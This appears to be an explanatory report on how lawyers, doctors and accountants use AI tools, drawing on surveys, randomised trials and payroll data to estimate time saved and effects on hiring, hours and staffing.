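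The official surveys don't separate the three professions, so the table uses separate sources for each. The figures for doctors come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Those for lawyers come from Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) and Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*. Those for accountants come from *AI in Practice*, a poll of Virginia accountants by their professional society, the VSCPA, and from surveys by Karbon and Intuit, which sell software to accountants. CPA Trendlines' *Accountants Race to Tame AI before AI Outruns the Practice* (2026) summarises the Karbon and Intuit surveys. Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) covers what users do with AI.

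| | Any use at work | Frequent use | Use in work for clients or patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 83% (Bloomberg Law survey) | 70% weekly (Law360 survey, law firms only) | 59% of users draft briefs or memos with it (Thomson Reuters Institute survey) |
| Doctors | 72% (American Medical Association survey) | No figure | 17% use it to help with diagnosis (same survey) |
| Accountants | 61% (Virginia survey) to 98% (Karbon survey) | 74% daily (Karbon survey) | 88% at least once in a year (Intuit survey) |

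In its summary, the association reports that over 80% of doctors use AI, but this includes the 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice had. Without them, the figure is 72%, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use is summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, and 28% use AI for visit notes or billing codes. Doctors have mostly adopted AI for reading and paperwork, which support consultations but don't replace them.

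Lawyers' use of AI has grown at least as fast. Nearly 70% of the more than 1,300 legal professionals surveyed by the legal software company 8am used generative AI for work in autumn 2025, more than double the share a year earlier (LawNext, 2026).

The figures for accountants are the least reliable. Only 144 of the 8,875 members the VSCPA contacted replied, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. Its 61% figure includes firms only testing a tool, and just 1% of respondents had fully integrated AI into their main work. Intuit's 88% counts anyone who used AI for one client service in twelve months. But in a 2025 survey of chartered accountants, 17% used AI for client services, according to FST Media. Ipsos' *AI and the Future of the Global Chartered Accountancy Profession* (2025) warns that the survey's respondents do not represent the whole profession.

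Individuals have adopted AI faster than their employers. In late 2025, only 40% of the Thomson Reuters Institute's respondents said their organisation used generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The respondents came from the company's contact lists and had to be familiar with AI, so 40% may be too high. More recently, 35% of people in tax and audit firms said they used AI tools their firm had not authorised, according to Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax and audit firm leaders*. Firms that don't know about this use can't account for any time it saves when they plan staffing.

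### What clients allow

Clients can also limit how much a firm uses AI. In the Thomson Reuters Institute survey, 41% of law firms and 37% of tax firms had some clients who told them to use AI and others who told them not to. About two-thirds of corporate clients thought their outside firms should use AI, but fewer than a fifth required it. Most didn't know whether their firms used it on their work.

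In the 8am survey, only 6% of legal professionals said clients were explicitly pushing for lower costs because of AI, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026). With so little pressure from clients, a firm can keep the benefit of any time AI saves, or not use AI to save time at all.

Zhang and colleagues found that the large American law firms that had integrated AI best earned less revenue per lawyer than those that had integrated it least. They matched financial data for 41 firms with ratings by Chambers Associate, a careers guide that sorts firms into four tiers by how well they have integrated AI. Firms in the top tier averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, and firms in the lowest tier averaged $1.61 million. This fits the paper's pricing model, in which the clients willing to pay most for a premium firm may also be the ones who forbid AI on their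 work.

The evidence for that link is weak. The correlation is 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the ratings reflect junior lawyers' opinions of their firms, not hours of use. A firm that earns less per lawyer may simply have more reason to cut costs. Access to the tools does not explain the difference, because all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that described their technology to Bloomberg Law had legal AI tools in 2025, according to its *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026).

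### From a quicker task to a shorter week

When AI saves a large share of the time spent on one task, it saves a much smaller share of the time spent on the whole job. Suppose a lawyer works 50 hours a week and spends 20 of them drafting documents. If AI cuts drafting time by 30%, the lawyer saves six hours, or 12% of the week. Two common complications reduce this saving further.

| | Hours saved per week | Share of the week |
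|---|---|---|
| AI cuts drafting time by 30% | 6 | 12% |
| Clients allow AI on only half of the drafting | 3 | 6% |
| Checking the AI's drafts takes an hour | 2 | 4% |

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants and legal professionals, and linked their answers to official pay records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the economists found no effect on recorded hours or earnings. Their data were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than a percent or two. The data end in 2024, before AI could do much of a professional's work unaided.

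Many people still use AI for only a small part of their week. Allen cites a November 2025 survey of American executives in which the largest group, 35%, used it for up to an hour a week.

### Where the saved time went

Trials on single tasks show much larger time savings. In a study published in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned 127 law students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with the legal tool Vincent AI, or without AI. Productivity, measured as the quality of the work relative to the time it took, rose on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. If quality had stayed the same, a 38% gain would mean 28% less time, and a 140% gain 58% less.

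Students who used o1-preview also handed in more invented material than students without AI, while those who used Vincent did not. The trial gave everyone the facts in advance and involved no clients, colleagues or courts, so it measured only the part of the job where AI helps most. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, GPT-4 cut the time for four legal tasks by between 12% and 32%.

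Some professionals use the saved time to take on more clients. In a 2025 paper, Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed the records of 79 small and midsize companies that used one firm's AI accounting software. Accountants who used AI served 55% more clients a week than those who did not, and moved about 8.5% of their time, or 3.4 hours of a 40-hour week, from data entry to tasks such as talking to clients and checking the work. Companies with the software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers were 12% more detailed.

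The 55% gap in clients served is too large to be the effect of AI alone. An accountant who frees 8.5% of the week and spends it all on new clients can serve only about 9% more. Choi and Xie did not randomly assign accountants to use AI, so much of the gap probably reflects differences between the accountants who adopt it and those who don't, or between their clients. The 8.5% figure is more useful for estimating how many accountants a firm needs.

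Doctors have gained less time. At the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to neither. Doctors given one of the scribes spent 9.5% less time writing notes than doctors given neither, while the other scribe made no clear difference. The doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If notes take a fifth of a doctor's day, a 9.5% saving frees about 2% of the day, or ten minutes. The San Francisco doctors who adopted a scribe saw slightly more patients.

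An AI tool tested in Kenya improved clinicians' work, though it wasn't designed to shorten it. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 visits at 15 of them. Randomly chosen clinicians had a tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them of likely mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI has an interest in the result. A tool like this would give a clinic a reason to buy AI while keeping its staff.

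In another study, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues randomly gave some of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies access to Microsoft's AI assistant for email, meetings and documents. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers, some of whom work for Microsoft, found no change in the amount or kind of work people did. One possible reason is that a worker who gets the tool alone can answer email faster but cannot reorganise the team's work around it.

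None of these studies found that an employer used the time saved to cut staff, but most did not look for this, and all tested AI from 2025 or earlier. Newer systems called agents, which can carry out a series of steps without a prompt for each one, could save more time. In late 2025, only 15% of the Thomson Reuters Institute's respondents worked for an organisation that used them. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta working paper from March 2026 found that labour productivity had risen by amounts that varied by industry, and executives expected larger gains during the year, especially in finance and highly skilled services, according to TechInformed.

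Most firms don't know what AI has done to their hours. Only 18% of the Thomson Reuters Institute's respondents said their organisation measured the return on its AI spending. The training company BARBRI interviewed ten leaders at nine law firms and found that most had rolled out AI tools before they had a way to tell whether lawyers were working differently, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026).

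### Hours by type of legal work

If AI were already shortening legal work, lawyers' hours should have fallen most in the fields where AI performs best. Zhang and colleagues compared AI's scores on Harvey's legal tasks with the hours that large American firms billed in nine fields. By 2025, hours in corporate work, litigation and employment law were 6% to 9% above 2019 levels, while hours in tax, bankruptcy and patents were 4% to 15% below them.

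Much of the gap in hours between the fields had opened by 2022, so AI may not be the main cause, even though it does relatively well at tax and patent work. AI's scores line up more closely with how far hours had fallen by then than with any change since. Tax hours have recovered from a weak period, and hours in litigation and employment law were still growing strongly in the third quarter of 2026. The rise in lawsuits by people without lawyers may have added to litigators' hours.

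### The gap among young workers

The strongest evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of American firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with and splits them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

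The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. If 12 of a firm's 100 employees leave each year and its staff need 12% fewer hours to do their work, it can shrink by 12% without dismissing anyone by hiring nobody for a year. The people who lose out are those it would have hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. In their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they note that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that part of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Other findings support an AI effect, as the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked and persists when they leave out technology companies. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other research that found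 less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so AI can't explain the start of the decline.

The finding also has little direct relevance to lawyers and doctors. Hardly any Americans qualify as either by 25, because both professions require a postgraduate degree. It is more relevant to accountants, who often start work at 22, and to assistants such as paralegals.

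Other studies, including the Danish one, find almost no effect on jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI in the survey period, which ended in January 2026. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI said it only helped people with their tasks. But firms that used it in more parts of the business were more likely to report cuts, so the 2% could rise as firms use AI more widely.

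These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Danish study measured people who already had jobs. A firm that leaves a graduate post unfilled may not count that as a reduction. Economy-wide totals can also hide a gap in one age group. In the ADP data, total employment grew by about 6% while the gap among young people opened.

### Lawyers, doctors and accountants

Lawyers' employment has held up. About ten months after graduating, 93.4% of American law graduates of 2024 had a job, the highest share the National Association for Law Placement has recorded. Large firms choose recruits up to two years before they start, so that figure reflects decisions made when AI was much weaker. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the number of lawyers employed by law firms was 4.1% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2024. The gap was 8.7% in 2021, during a hiring boom, so its narrowing since then is not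 evidence that AI has reduced employment.

The number of new doctors depends mainly on the number of training places, and American hospitals offered a record 43,237 in 2025. AI that saves a doctor ten minutes a day has no visible effect on a profession with unfilled posts and long waiting lists. AI scribes most directly threaten the jobs of the assistants whom some doctors pay to take notes.

Large accounting firms have made the most visible cuts. In April 2026 KPMG said it would remove about 10% of the partners in its American audit business, which has about 1,400 partners and managing directors, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Cut 10% of US Audit Partners to Reshape Practice* (2026). The firm, which had already offered partners early retirement, described the cut as part of a plan begun several years earlier to match the "size, shape and skills" of its team to its audit platform.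 A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg Law that KPMG had more audit partners than its rivals.

KPMG did not name AI in the statement that Bloomberg Law quotes, though the reporter notes that AI increasingly handles important steps of an audit. The firm was not short of work, since its audit revenue was growing and it had gained more listed clients than its main competitors. An earlier cut of 195 audit jobs was a response to low staff turnover, because a firm that few people leave can't shrink by pausing recruitment and has to cut existing staff. KPMG's British firm also told nearly 600 audit staff in March that their jobs were at risk. KPMG is only one firm, and it has an unusually large number of partners, so its cuts are poor evidence about auditors in general.

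PwC's plans fit the payroll data more closely. Business Insider reported in 2025 that the firm intended to cut its yearly hiring of American graduates by about a third over three years, from 3,242 to 2,197, with a deeper cut in audit. PwC named both technology and low staff turnover as reasons. The plan covers only PwC, and smaller accounting firms still complain that they can't find enough graduates.

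### The pace from tool to staffing

Law firms have the best figures for tracing a new tool's effect on staff numbers. Their lawyers have AI tools, which made single tasks much quicker in trials. Yet in the Thomson Reuters index for the first quarter of 2026, hours per lawyer were only 0.4% lower than a year earlier. Demand rose 2.7%, so the firms must have had about 3% more lawyers.

If AI saved each lawyer 12% of the week, the same staff could handle about 14% more work (1/0.88). Demand growing at 2.7% a year would use up that capacity in just under five years, and a firm could hire slightly fewer people each year until it did. For experienced professionals, savings of the size that current studies support would therefore probably slow growth in numbers before causing any fall. The effect would reach trainees sooner, because a firm can change its graduate intake within a year or two.
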